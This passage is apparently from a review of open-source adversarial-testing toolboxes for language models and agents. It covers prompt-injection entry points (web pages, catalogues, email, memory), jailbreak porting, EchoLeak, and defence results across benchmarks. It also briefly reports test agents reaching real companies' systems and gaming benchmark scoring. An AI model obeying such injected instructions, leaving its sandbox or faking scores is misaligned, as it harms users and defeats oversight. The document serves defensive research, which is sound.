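MART, Intel Labs' toolkit for composing attacks from parts, had no such second sponsor. It acknowledges DARPA funding under a contract number that matches the GARD call for proposals. *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit* now warns users that Intel "will not" actively maintain the code and that the code may contain outdated components or known security vulnerabilities. Its installation example uses PyTorch 1.12.1, from 2022. The code is still available, but users may have to update it before running it with current models.

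Microsoft's Counterfit shows that a rich owner does not guarantee continued development. Counterfit put several existing libraries behind one command-line tool and could attack image, text and tabular models. Microsoft was still announcing updates to it in December 2021 (*Best practices for AI security risk management*, 2021). But when attention turned to language models, Microsoft (2024) launched a separate framework, PyRIT. The setup instructions in Microsoft's *Counterfit* still use Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2024, and its sample targets include classifiers for handwritten digits and film reviews.

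Four of these six libraries therefore slowed or stopped, for different reasons. GARD helped pay for ART, Armory and MART, and what happened to them afterwards depended on whether someone else wanted the code enough to pay for it. A researcher choosing a library would learn more from finding out who will need it next year than from counting the attacks it includes.

### Tools that their owners use

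The three best-supported tools for language models belong to organisations that use them in their own work or products. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies parts for building automated attacks, such as targets, converters that change a prompt, and judges. In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, a commercial service for developing AI applications (Microsoft, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025). PyRIT had 2,478 GitHub stars in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, and about 3,800 a year later.

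garak, which NVIDIA owns, is a scanner that sends a large collection of test prompts to a model and looks for bad replies. Rubinlake counts releases in May, August and September 2026 and reports that NVIDIA has pledged to contribute to the project in the long term. NVIDIA also uses garak inside NeMo Auditor, a product in early access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, a general framework for evaluating language models. The institute published Inspect in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own evaluations of advanced models, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. By June 2026, developers had recorded 6,128 changes to the code, according to a copy of UK AISI's *inspect_ai*. UK AISI also reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use its tools, but gives no numbers. Inspect is more a harness than a library of attacks. Other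 people can publish extensions as separate packages, as UK AISI's *Inspect* explains, so the institute doesn't have to maintain every attack run through it.

Active development of a toolbox can create extra work for researchers. Microsoft's *Releases* records that Microsoft rewrote large parts of PyRIT in version 0.10.0 and afterwards promised users a transition period for interface changes. Version 0.13.0 then replaced one of the objects that describe a target. Anyone who had written modules for the old interfaces might have had to revise them, even if the attacks had not changed.

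garak's results change as well. Rubinlake reports that the maintainers make the tests harder over time and warn against relying on pass rates more than six months old. In garak's *FAQ*, they answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, because different tests do not share a common scale. These limits need not trouble a company that scans its chatbot before each release and reads the suspicious replies. For a researcher comparing a new defence with last year's results, they are a serious problem, and the safest course is to run both defences on the same saved version.

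### The number of toolboxes

Researchers who want to use a shared framework have a growing number to choose from. EasyJailbreak, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety, OpenRT, *AdversariaLLM*, PIArena and Jailbreak Foundry all appeared between 2024 and 2026, and these nine don't include commercial scanners. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular scanners and described 16 in its supplementary material. The four it tested had the same basic design, which paired each attack with a judge.

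Every new toolbox reduces the saving that justified the first one. If *k* toolboxes each include the same attacks, targets and benchmarks, the number of adapters rises to

k(a + t + b)

In the earlier example of 30 attacks, 10 targets and 2 benchmarks, one toolbox needed 42 adapters instead of 600 separate connections. Eight toolboxes would need 336 adapters, which removes more than half of the saving, and 15 would need 630, more than connecting everything by hand. The waste is smaller in practice because toolboxes differ in scope. PIArena, for instance, is for prompt injection, while most of the others are for jailbreaks. But GCG and PAIR have been packaged many times.

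Technical differences explain some of the duplication. In the days of image classifiers, *Foolbox Native* justified its separate library partly on the grounds that CleverHans had traditionally supported only TensorFlow, while Foolbox worked with three machine-learning frameworks. Incentives probably explain some of it too, because a new toolbox can be the subject of a paper, while an adapter that adds one missing feature to an existing toolbox usually can't.

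Papers that introduce toolboxes have to say why the existing ones won't do, and their comparison tables can make the case look stronger than it is. *AdversariaLLM* compares its toolbox with StrongREJECT, garak, HarmBench and PandaGuard on five features:

- tests of harmful replies
- tests of whether the model refuses harmless requests
- attacks on the model's internal representation of text
- records of how much computation each attack used
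- repeated sampling to estimate how often the model gives a harmful reply.

All five toolboxes have the first feature, and garak partly has the fourth because it records how long a whole run takes. Only *AdversariaLLM* has all five features. The tables in PIArena and in DoomArena, a framework for testing agents, also list their own tool as the only one that meets every criterion.

These tables may be accurate, but the people who chose the columns had already decided what to build. If *AdversariaLLM* had included a column for add-on defences, PandaGuard would have met that criterion, unlike the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox. A column for commercial models would have favoured garak, which can test models from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service, among others, while the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox focused on open models.

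Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu compared four scanners, none of them made by Fujitsu. Of the six yes-or-no features in their table, Giskard had five, PyRIT three, garak two and Meta's CyberSecEval one. CyberSecEval specialises in testing whether models write insecure code, so a team studying that question might still prefer it to the other three.

### Why SpecterOps built its own tool

Practitioners who like an existing framework may still want something different. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) introduces a chatbot-testing tool from the security company SpecterOps. He calls PyRIT a strong project that has helped replace one-off scripts with reusable parts. But he objects that PyRIT's users have to decide which parts to combine, and he argues that operators (the people who run the tests) shouldn't need to write connecting code for every assessment.

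Gupta describes a problem that a library of attacks does not solve by itself. Testing ten requests with 20 techniques takes 200 runs, and each run depends on the target's settings, its standing instructions and the model that judges the reply. Operators who copy prompts into a chatbot and save screenshots soon lose track of which prompt produced which reply, and they may forget the control run without an attack. Jailbreaker lets them set up the target, the attacking model and the judge through a web page, run a grid of tests, retry failed ones and compare results before and after a change.

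This is a good reason to want a different interface, but it doesn't show that SpecterOps needed another set of attacks. Jailbreaker includes PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and other published methods that other toolboxes already provided. The company could perhaps have built its web interface on top of PyRIT, which Gupta acknowledges has its own graphical interface. He says some ideas derived from PyRIT fit well into Jailbreaker, and that people can use both. He doesn't explain why SpecterOps didn't contribute the missing workflow to PyRIT, and he gives no measurements of how much time Jailbreaker saves or how closely its attacks match the originals.

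Jailbreaker doesn't support the case for writing new code for every test either, because SpecterOps released it so that other people could run the same tests repeatedly. It has separate roles for targets, attackers and judges. Gupta agrees with the supporters of shared toolboxes about the problem, and his solution is another toolbox.

### When everyone uses the same faulty code

Some researchers worry that a fault in a shared module would spoil every paper that used it. Suppose 40 groups use an attack, and any version of its code has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. If each group writes its own version, about four will have faulty code. If all 40 share one version, the expected number is still four, but there is a 90% chance that none of them have faulty code and a 10% chance that they all do. If the shared code were faulty, the groups' results would agree, and readers might mistake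 the agreement for independent confirmation.

Sharing helps if somebody notices the fault. If each of the 40 groups has an independent 5% chance of noticing it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

With shared code, a single report can lead to a repair for everyone, whereas groups with separate code must each find their own faults. But this advantage depends on how easy the fault is to notice. If each group has only a 0.1% chance of noticing it, the probability that anyone does is about 4%. A wrong default that still produces a believable success rate is closer to this case than a crash, which is much easier to notice.

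The Foolbox release notes list many faults that developers found and repaired once for all users. Version 3.3.2 added an attack called AdamPGD, named after the optimisation method Adam. According to Ecosyste.ms, version 3.3.3 fixed a bug that had kept the attack from using Adam. Anyone who ran it in the meantime got results for a different method under that name. Another release contained a "serious bug fix" for an attack that adds random black and white dots to an image, and the developers credited two outside users. In the notes for other releases, they thanked users for fixes to the LocalSearch, HopSkipJump and DDN attacks.

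Repairs sometimes took several attempts or a long time. Foolbox's developers fixed the Brendel-Bethge attack in at least three releases, the last time with help from Wieland Brendel, one of the attack's inventors. They added the HopSkipJump attack to the rewritten library in version 3.1.0 and fixed a fault in the attack more than a year later, in version 3.3.2. If the fault dated from the move to the rewritten library, everyone who used Foolbox's HopSkipJump between those releases was exposed to it.

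These cases favour shared code, but release notes are a biased sample because they list only the faults that people found. A setting like ART's five restarts, which weakened APGD without producing an error, could easily go unnoticed and never be listed.

Brokman and colleagues found a weakness that affected everyone who trusted a tool's default settings. They ran the four scanners against four language models, labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of the scanners' own judges. garak's judges had an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's judges, which used language models, made the fewest errors. The tests used versions from 2024, so they don't measure the accuracy of current versions, but garak's *FAQ* still describes most of its judges as classifiers or searches for particular words. No single repair could remove this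 weakness, because the developers would have to replace many of the judges, and users would then have to pay for more model calls.

A known fault still needs someone to fix it. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical security flaw in versions of ART up to 1.20.1, the latest release on record, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw is in a component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. When the component loads a saved model, it also accepts arbitrary Python objects, which could let a doctored file run an attacker's code. Many ART users never use it, but the rest remain exposed until they change the code themselves or the maintainers publish a fix.

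Users must also install the fix. In the quarter that pepy.tech measured, 63% of ART's downloads were of version 1.20.1 and the rest were of older versions. Some users may have had good reasons to choose an older version, such as reproducing an old result or keeping an attack that was later removed. But if a new release corrected a fault in an attack, more than a third of downloads might still contain the fault.

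Purpose-built code gives less protection from shared errors than it appears to, because researchers copy from each other. According to *AdversariaLLM*, both HarmBench and GCG's original code had the incomplete check that let through token sequences no attacker could send as text. Private repositories also rely on the same software to load models, so a wrong message template on Hugging Face can affect dozens of otherwise unrelated projects. When a fault spreads by copying, no one has a list of the copies, and fixing the original does not fix them.

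Independent code is most useful for checking a shared module, provided its author works from the paper instead of copying the module. If the two versions disagree on the same target and test cases, at least one probably contains a fault or an undocumented setting. One such comparison benefits everyone who uses the module, whereas 40 groups that each write a private version may never compare them. Version numbers help readers reassess published papers. A reader who sees that a paper used AdamPGD from Foolbox 3.3.2 can look up the fault and discount the result, but can't do the same for a one-off script with no release notes.

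## Whether one interface can hold agents and whole applications

Most of the modules described so far expect a target that takes text and returns text. An agent is harder to package, because it also uses tools, and what the tools return affects what it does next. Suppose the team turns its summariser into an office assistant that reads email, browses the web, orders supplies from an online shop and keeps notes for later sessions. The tea seller can now aim higher than an advertisement and try to make the assistant order the tea. The hidden instruction could enter in several places:

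| Place of entry | Who could write there | What the harness must control |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | anyone who can edit it or buy an advertisement on it | the page the agent receives |
| A product description | a seller | the shop's catalogue |
| An email | anyone who knows the address | the inbox |
| The assistant's notes | the author of anything it saved earlier | the memory, across several sessions |
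| A message from another agent | whoever controls that agent | the other agent's replies |

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let an attacker use a doctored email to make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

Supporters of shared modules argue that the same attack can be reused across targets, with a small adapter to deliver it to the right place in each one. Sceptics reply that an attack on an agent depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. They argue that a common interface therefore either leaves most of the work to the user or simplifies the agent so much that the test no longer resembles real use.

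### How DoomArena delivers an attack

The most explicit attempt at such an adapter is a framework that Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, designed to add attacks to existing agent benchmarks. It has four kinds of part:

- A task is something the user wants done, with a check that the agent has done it.
- An attack produces malicious content, such as a piece of text or an image, and needs no knowledge of the task.
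- An attack configuration states the threat model. It names the attackable component (the part of the system that the attacker controls), the attack to use and a success filter, which decides whether the attack has worked.
- An attack gateway wraps the agent's environment and puts the malicious content where the configuration says.

In a run with the office assistant, the harness might reset the environment and tell the assistant to order printer paper. The assistant searches the shop's catalogue. Before the results reach it, the gateway gets text from the attack module and inserts it into a product description. The assistant reads the description and chooses its next action. The success filter checks whether the assistant has ordered the tea, and the task's own check covers whether it has ordered the printer paper. If the assistant orders both, the user may not notice anything wrong, so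 DoomArena reports the share of such runs separately.

Boisvert and colleagues illustrate the design with customer-service agents from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Switching from one threat model to another means changing three entries:

| Entry | Malicious user | Malicious catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable component | the user | the product catalogue |
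| Attack choice | talking the agent into a refund | stealing information |
| Success filter | the agent issued a refund | the agent revealed the customer's details |

According to Boisvert and colleagues, this small change raised the ASR in the airline environment from 2.7% to 39.1%. Their table of results shows that more had changed than the configuration. The 2.7% comes from an airline's agent, but the 39.1% comes from a shop's agent, which also used a different method for choosing its actions. The jump is therefore not a measure of what the three entries do. It was also peculiar to one model:

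| Model, without a defence | ASR, malicious user (airline) | ASR, malicious catalogue (shop) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 39.1% |

The reversal in the ranking is more useful than the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of the three models against a malicious user and the most vulnerable to a malicious catalogue, though the gap between it and GPT-4o in the second test was only about five of the 115 tasks. A company that tested against only one of these threats could have picked the wrong model for the other. All three models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures show how results vary with the threat but don't measure how safe agents are today.

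When Boisvert and colleagues combined a malicious user with a malicious catalogue, GPT-4o's ASR rose to 70.8%, from 34.8% with the catalogue alone. The two figures have different denominators, because the combined figure counts only the runs in which both attacks could take effect.

The experiments with web agents are a cleaner test of portability because they use the same attacks on copies of a discussion site and an online shop. The attacker buys advertising space on the page for a banner or a pop-up window.

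| Attack | GPT-4o, discussion site | GPT-4o, shop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discussion site | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 80.7% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Pop-up | 97.4% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 42.7% |

The attacks ran on both sites, as intended, but their success rates differed. The success rate of pop-up attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by more than half when only the site and its tasks changed. A team that reuses an attack module in a new environment doesn't have to rewrite the attack, but it still has to measure the success rate there.

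### The parts people still write by hand

Each new environment needs its own gateway. Boisvert and colleagues built one for τ-bench and one for BrowserGym, a framework for testing web agents, and sketched a third for agents that operate a desktop computer. The gateway can be short if the environment follows a common convention for resetting and advancing a simulation. Researchers can attack only the components that the gateway's author provided for, though adding another component may take just a few lines of code.

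Success filters rarely transfer either. A web filter may check whether the browser opened a particular address, while the filter in the airline test checks whether the agent called the tool that issues refunds. A filter that checks whether the agent ordered the tea depends on how the shop records orders.

A rough count shows who benefits. Suppose a toolbox has *a* attacks and *e* environments, and each environment has *p* places of entry and *g* possible goals for the attacker. If each place and each goal needs its own piece of code, the toolbox needs

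a + e(p + g)

pieces to cover *a* × *e* × *p* × *g* combinations. With 30 attacks, five environments, four places and four goals, that is 70 pieces for 2,400 combinations, a large saving. But a 31st attack takes one new piece while a sixth environment takes eight. People who invent attacks gain most from this arrangement. The team gains less, because its office assistant is a new environment, and it would have to write the gateway and the filters before it could run a single packaged attack.

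Even the attacks in DoomArena depend more on their surroundings than the design suggests. Boisvert and colleagues tailored the text of the pop-up to the way one piece of software, AgentLab, presents web pages to an agent. A team whose agent sees pages as screenshots would probably need to rewrite the text.

Defences raise a further difficulty, because the interface must specify what happens once a defence detects something. In DoomArena, the agent abandons the task, which then counts as failed. With GPT-4o as the detector, the ASR in the web tests fell to zero, but so did the share of tasks the agents completed under attack. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded every time. ASR doesn't record this kind of success, and few researchers have tried to prevent it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026)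 reviewed 41 published defences and found none that protected an agent's availability.

A defence can also fit the interface but be unsuited to the attacks. Boisvert and colleagues report that Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe messages, caught none of the attacks on the customer-service agents. They had set it to flag only one of its 14 categories, the misuse of code interpreters, and neither a wrongful refund nor a leaked postcode obviously belongs there. The result shows that this setting failed, but not how the classifier would have done with all its categories switched on.

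### AgentDojo's self-contained world

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind much of the evidence about adaptive attacks, supplies its own environment of simulated email, banking, travel and office tools, so it doesn't need a gateway. Its developers know exactly what state the environment should be in after each task, so a short program can check whether the agent paid the wrong person. Researchers can add tasks, attacks and defences. But, as Boisvert and colleagues point out, every task must exist inside AgentDojo, so researchers can't simply plug in τ-bench or a company's own application.

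A shared environment makes results comparable only up to a point. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having 629 security test cases, while Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, count 949, perhaps because the benchmark grew between versions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 57.7% for GPT-4o without a defence. Geng and colleagues measured 42% for GPT-4o, apparently with the same fixed attack. This gap of almost 16 points is larger than many of the differences researchers report between defences, so comparing figures from two papers requires knowing which version of the benchmark and which snapshot of the model each one used.

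### Moving defences from one benchmark to another

PIArena, the platform for testing prompt-injection defences, offers direct evidence on whether modules can move between agents. Geng and colleagues connected the eight defences they had already packaged to four agent benchmarks: AgentDojo; AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and more tools than AgentDojo; InjecAgent, which simulates a single tool call; and WASP, which tests agents that browse websites. The table gives results for the four defences that do more than block a suspicious input.

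| Defence | ASR, InjecAgent | Utility and ASR, AgentDojo | Utility and ASR, AgentDyn | Utility and ASR, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 52%, 42% | 56%, 40% | 62%, 37% |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 63%, 7% | 43%, 7% | 61%, 38% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 19%, 0% | 7%, 4% | 56%, 6% |
| DataFilter | 0% | 68%, 8% | 25%, 3% | 6%, 27% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 38%, 6% | 6%, 1% | 62%, 37% |

InjecAgent's tool calls are fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure utility. The utility figures for the other benchmarks probably come from runs under attack, because Geng and colleagues report no utility for detectors, and two defences had higher utility on AgentDojo than the undefended agent.

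All four defences look excellent on InjecAgent, but problems appear on the other benchmarks. SecAlign++ stopped every attack on AgentDojo but cut utility from 52% to 19%, so the agent failed at most of its work. DataFilter had the best utility on AgentDojo and by far the worst on WASP. PISanitizer reduced the ASR to 7% on two benchmarks but did not reduce it on the third. These reversals support the case for portable modules, because no one could have predicted them from the defences' scores on summaries and questions, and Geng and colleagues needed relatively little new code to find them.

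The comparison is less even than it appears in the table. Geng and colleagues ran AgentDojo and AgentDyn with GPT-4o as the agent's model. SecAlign++ is a specially trained model, so it presumably replaced GPT-4o in its row. Some of its lost utility may come from a weaker underlying model rather than from the training against injections. A contract that treats a filter in front of the model and a different model as the same kind of module makes such differences easy to overlook.

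WASP would not fit the platform in its original form because it has an agent browse live copies of websites over many steps. Geng and colleagues reduced each of 84 test cases to the one page that contained the planted instruction. They showed the model that page, searched its answer for keywords that belong in the correct action, and asked GPT-4o to judge whether the model had started to follow the attacker.

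This simplification made it impossible to reproduce one of WASP's main findings. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of WASP's cases, but agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP's developers called this "security by incompetence", since a more capable agent might well have succeeded. With a single static page, researchers can't distinguish an agent that would have completed the attack from one that would have failed on the next page.

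Defences, like attacks, can fail to reproduce their original results when moved to another framework. PromptArmor's developers reported an attack success rate of 0.47% and utility under attack of 68.7% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In PIArena, PromptArmor's attack success rate was 6% and utility was 38%. One possible reason, according to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, is that PromptArmor used different standing instructions for each benchmark, so one packaged version can't reproduce all its published results. They also say that they could not fully reproduce the published results for PromptArmor, MELON or CaMeL, and copied the original figures into their comparison.

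Many defences cannot be added through a simple hook. Of the 41 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 22 work as plug-ins outside the agent, eight change the structure of the prompt, seven require large changes to the agent's design, and four replace the model. An interface that gives defences access only to what enters and leaves the agent would therefore cover about half of them. CaMeL, which held up best in AutoDojo's tests, is among those that need a redesigned agent.

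### Tests that ignore what the agent is doing

Portable modules are only as useful as the benchmarks they run on, and several groups have criticised those benchmarks since 2025. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did so by building a deliberately simple defence, in which a second language model sits between the agent and its tools, is given the user's task, and removes anything suspicious from each tool's reply. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. Utility fell from 83% to 74% without an attack and rose from 50% to 69% under attack.

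The defence worked on four benchmarks without any tuning, largely because it sits between the agent and its tools, where all four benchmarks pass text. This is the part of an agent for which a shared interface is easiest to write. A companion module, which strips unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools, had nothing to strip on two of the benchmarks because their tools take no input.

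Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, and proposed a series of stronger attacks that ends with an adaptive one. They nevertheless claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract, although the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench (ASB) was still 16.3%, down from 68.8%. They attribute the remaining successes to ASB's scoring rule, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success even when the tool does something harmless.

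One of the four benchmarks, τ-bench, had no attacks of its own, so the researchers added some with DoomArena, a framework built for this purpose. This shows that the design can save work, but it isn't evidence that outsiders have adopted it, because several of the researchers had also helped write DoomArena.

Scoring rules can also count successful attacks as failures. Wang and colleagues examined five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent, and found that four relied mainly on strict yes-or-no checks, such as whether a particular tool call took place. They argue that such checks miss attacks that achieve the attacker's aim in an unexpected way. If the team's filter checked for an order of one particular tea, it would record a failure when the assistant ordered a different tea from the same seller.

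Their main criticism is that in all five benchmarks, the user's request contains everything the agent needs to plan its actions, and the attacks are fixed templates unrelated to the task. Real requests are often less complete. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice in an email, the agent has to get the account number from the email, and an attacker can redirect the payment by changing that number, without giving the agent any instruction. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences could not support tasks of this kind, because those defences treat the user's words as the only legitimate source of direction. Such defences still look both safe and useful on the existing benchmarks, which don't include these tasks.

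To test this, they built a benchmark called AgentPI with five types of task in which the next step depends on something the agent has just read. On GPT-4o mini, MELON and Progent stopped nearly all the attacks that tried to make the agent use an unauthorised tool. Neither did much better than an undefended agent when the attack altered a value passed to a permitted tool, or misled the agent about which branch of an if-then request to follow. Progent's utility was also below 30%. Progent had held up well against AutoDojo's attacks on the same model, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

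Tasks in agent benchmarks have also tended to be short. *AgentDyn* (2026) calculates that AgentDojo's tasks take three steps on average and classes InjecAgent and ASB as single-step, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe ASB's tasks as having two stages. A defence that occasionally removes something useful does little damage in a three-step task but may ruin a long one. PIArena's results are consistent with this, since utility with the DataFilter defence was 68% on AgentDojo and 25% on AgentDyn.

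Some places of entry are missing altogether. *Bad Memory* notes that AgentDojo tests attacks within a single session, so it can't show what happens when an agent saves a planted instruction in its memory and acts on it days later. This gap exists partly because harnesses usually reset everything before each run to keep the runs independent. In a test of the office assistant's notes, a full reset would delete the planted note before it could do any harm. The contract would need to define a sequence of sessions and specify what persists between them.

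### One tool for every task

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October 2026, gets a uniform interface in a different way. It gives every agent a single tool, the command line, and allows one command per turn. The agent uses it to read files, install software and contact websites. This makes the interface almost as simple as a chat model's, which takes in text and returns text, without limiting the agent to a few artificial tools.

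INFUSE has 40 tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attacks. The attacks can enter through file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Each attack lists which of these it can use, and the harness pairs it only with tasks that have at least one of them. Of the 2,240 possible pairs, no model was tested on more than 1,977. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as measured by programs that checked for traces such as a changed password file.

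The two ways of scoring sometimes disagreed about which model was safer. GPT-5.4 had a lower ASR than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite according to the judge (12.6% against 17.6%), but a higher one according to the programs' checks (19.6% against 15.3%). The judge missed some attacks that human labelers had marked as successful, and a panel of three judging models agreed with the labelers much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, at 3.2%, but Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit in the harness had cut many of its runs short.

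They then checked whether the results held outside their own harness by replaying 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools that give the model more structured ways to act. The model, task and attack stayed the same, but the attack worked again in only 102 cases (22.4%).

This looks like strong evidence against treating an agent as a model with interchangeable surroundings, since most of the successes disappeared when the surroundings changed, but two things probably exaggerate the effect. Models do not behave identically on every run, so a replay of past successes would have produced some failures even in the original harness. Some agents may also have worked poorly with the new tools. GPT-4o mini completed 62.6% of its tasks under attack in the main experiment but only 20.5% of the replayed ones in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex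 CLI. These figures aren't directly comparable because the replayed cases were not a random sample, but an agent that completes so few tasks will also fail to carry out many of the attacker's instructions.

Even if the true effect is half as large, a team can't use an ASR measured in one harness as an estimate for its own product. It can reuse the attack texts, many of the test cases, and a defence that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway, success filters and measurements have to come from the application itself.

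### Keeping the agent inside the test

An agent that can run commands could damage real systems during a test, so a portable target has to include its own isolation. INFUSE runs each case in a new container, a sealed-off software environment, with read-only system files, restricted access to outside networks and a limit on computation. If a toolbox supplied the agent and tasks without these restrictions, every user would have to set up the restrictions themselves, and they might not notice a mistake because the harness would still produce an ASR. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let models under evaluation reach the systems of real companies. Sharing a test environment involves the same trade-off as sharing attack code, except that an unnoticed mistake could harm outsiders as well as spoil results.

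The harness also needs protection from the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found designs that let the agent reach the correct answers or had the scoring program execute data the agent controlled. An agent could then earn a good score without doing the task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) urges researchers to examine benchmarks as suspiciously as any other system that is claimed to be secure. A shared toolbox should therefore keep the judge and the answers outside the agent's container. INFUSE does so only in part, because its programs check the container while it is still running, and an agent with a command line might have altered the files they check.

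## Whether coding agents remove the cost of porting

Arguments about shared toolboxes usually assume that a person has to port each attack. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs, may have changed that. Fang and colleagues report that agents turned 30 published jailbreaks into Jailbreak Foundry modules in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Porting this fast could make a shared library practical, but it could also make one unnecessary if any team can get its own port of an attack in half an hour.

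The earlier cost formula helps to compare these possibilities. In the example with 600 combinations and 42 adapters, modules reduced the work from 3,000 hours to 768. If an agent cuts the time to write each connection or adapter from four hours to half an hour, and each check still takes an hour, the totals become

separate connections: 600 × (0.5 + 1) = 900 hours

with modules: 42 × 0.5 + 600 × 1 = 621 hours

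The saving from modules falls from 74% to 31%, and checking takes up 600 of the remaining 621 hours. This probably understates the value of a library, because Jailbreak Foundry's agents built on 2,014 lines of shared code and might have taken longer without it. But it shows that agents remove most of the work of porting only if their ports need little checking.

### How Jailbreak Foundry builds a module

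The system converts a paper to plain text and looks for the inventors' code. Three agents, each using a different company's model, then build the module. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper, including its appendices, and writes a detailed plan of the attack's steps, prompts and settings, showing where each belongs in the contract. The coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) writes the module and makes sure it runs on at least one test case. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the plan line by line but never runs it. It accepts the module only if every required part is present and no undocumented addition changes how the attack behaves.

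The auditor gives the plan priority over the contract, and the contract priority over the inventors' code, which it consults only where the plan is unclear. This order stops the auditor from inventing requirements, but it also lets mistakes in the plan reach the finished module. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner model with Kimi K2.5, the ASR of a complex attack called GTA fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. A simpler attack, PUZZLED, did slightly better with the Kimi planner. They ran each variation only once per attack, so small differences mean little, but the GTA result suggests that a bad plan can be worse than having no plan.

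If the auditor rejects a module, the coder revises it and the auditor checks it again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Eleven of the 30 attacks took five rounds, the most any attack took. According to Fang and colleagues' conference slides, if the rounds run out, the system accepts the best candidate even without the auditor's approval.

In the last step, the system tests the module under the conditions of the original paper, with the same model and requests and, where practical, the same judge. GPT-4o replaced the human judges used in the original papers for three attacks. If the module's ASR is more than 10 points below the published figure, a longer-running agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause. It can patch the module and, if necessary, the code that tests it. The system keeps the new version if its ASR is at least as high as before.

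The 28.2 minutes cover planning, coding, auditing and the coder's own trial runs, but not this last test. Build times ranged from 3 to 96 minutes, and the test can take longer than the build. For example, 20 attempts on each of 50 requests, at five seconds per attempt, would take 83 minutes if run one after another. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack, of which 3.24 million were cached text that the models had already processed.

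### How closely the modules match the papers

Across the 30 attacks, the reproduced ASR was on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one. Individual gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and their average size, ignoring the direction, was 5.7 points. For three attacks, the gap that Fang and colleagues print does not match the two success rates beside it. Recalculating those gaps leaves the mean at +0.26 but raises the average size to 5.9 points. The recalculated gaps fall into these groups:

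| Gap between reproduced and published ASR | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 18 |
| more than 5 and up to 10 points | 6 |
| more than 10 points too low | 2 |
| more than 10 points too high | 4 |

The mean of +0.26 is weak evidence of fidelity because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The repair step also raised the mean. Six attacks fell far enough short to qualify for repair, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without that improvement, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5. The four attacks that overshot by more than 10 points received no similar check, although a coding error can make an attack too strong as easily as too weak.

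The port of SATA-MLM exceeded its published result by the most, reaching 88% compared with 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to stronger retries, which reduced invalid outputs. A team testing a defence might prefer the stronger version, but it is not a faithful copy of the published attack.

Chance could explain many of the smaller gaps. More than half of the reproduced rates are even whole-number percentages, which suggests that each test used about 50 requests. If an attack's true success rate were 80%, a test on 50 requests would miss it by four or five points on average. Most of the modules may therefore be as accurate as these tests could show, but the tests could not have detected a fault that changed the ASR by only a few points.

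Even identical success rates would not prove that the methods were the same, so Fang and colleagues made three further checks:

- They ran the original and reproduced versions of Past-Tense, which rewords a request up to 20 times, on three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two. For one of these, the original needed one attempt and the module three.
- They examined 50 prompts from the QueryAttack module, and all had the intended structure.
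- They compared four modules with the inventors' code on eight criteria, such as the order of steps, the search budget and the stopping rule. All four passed, with scores of 12 to 16 out of 16.

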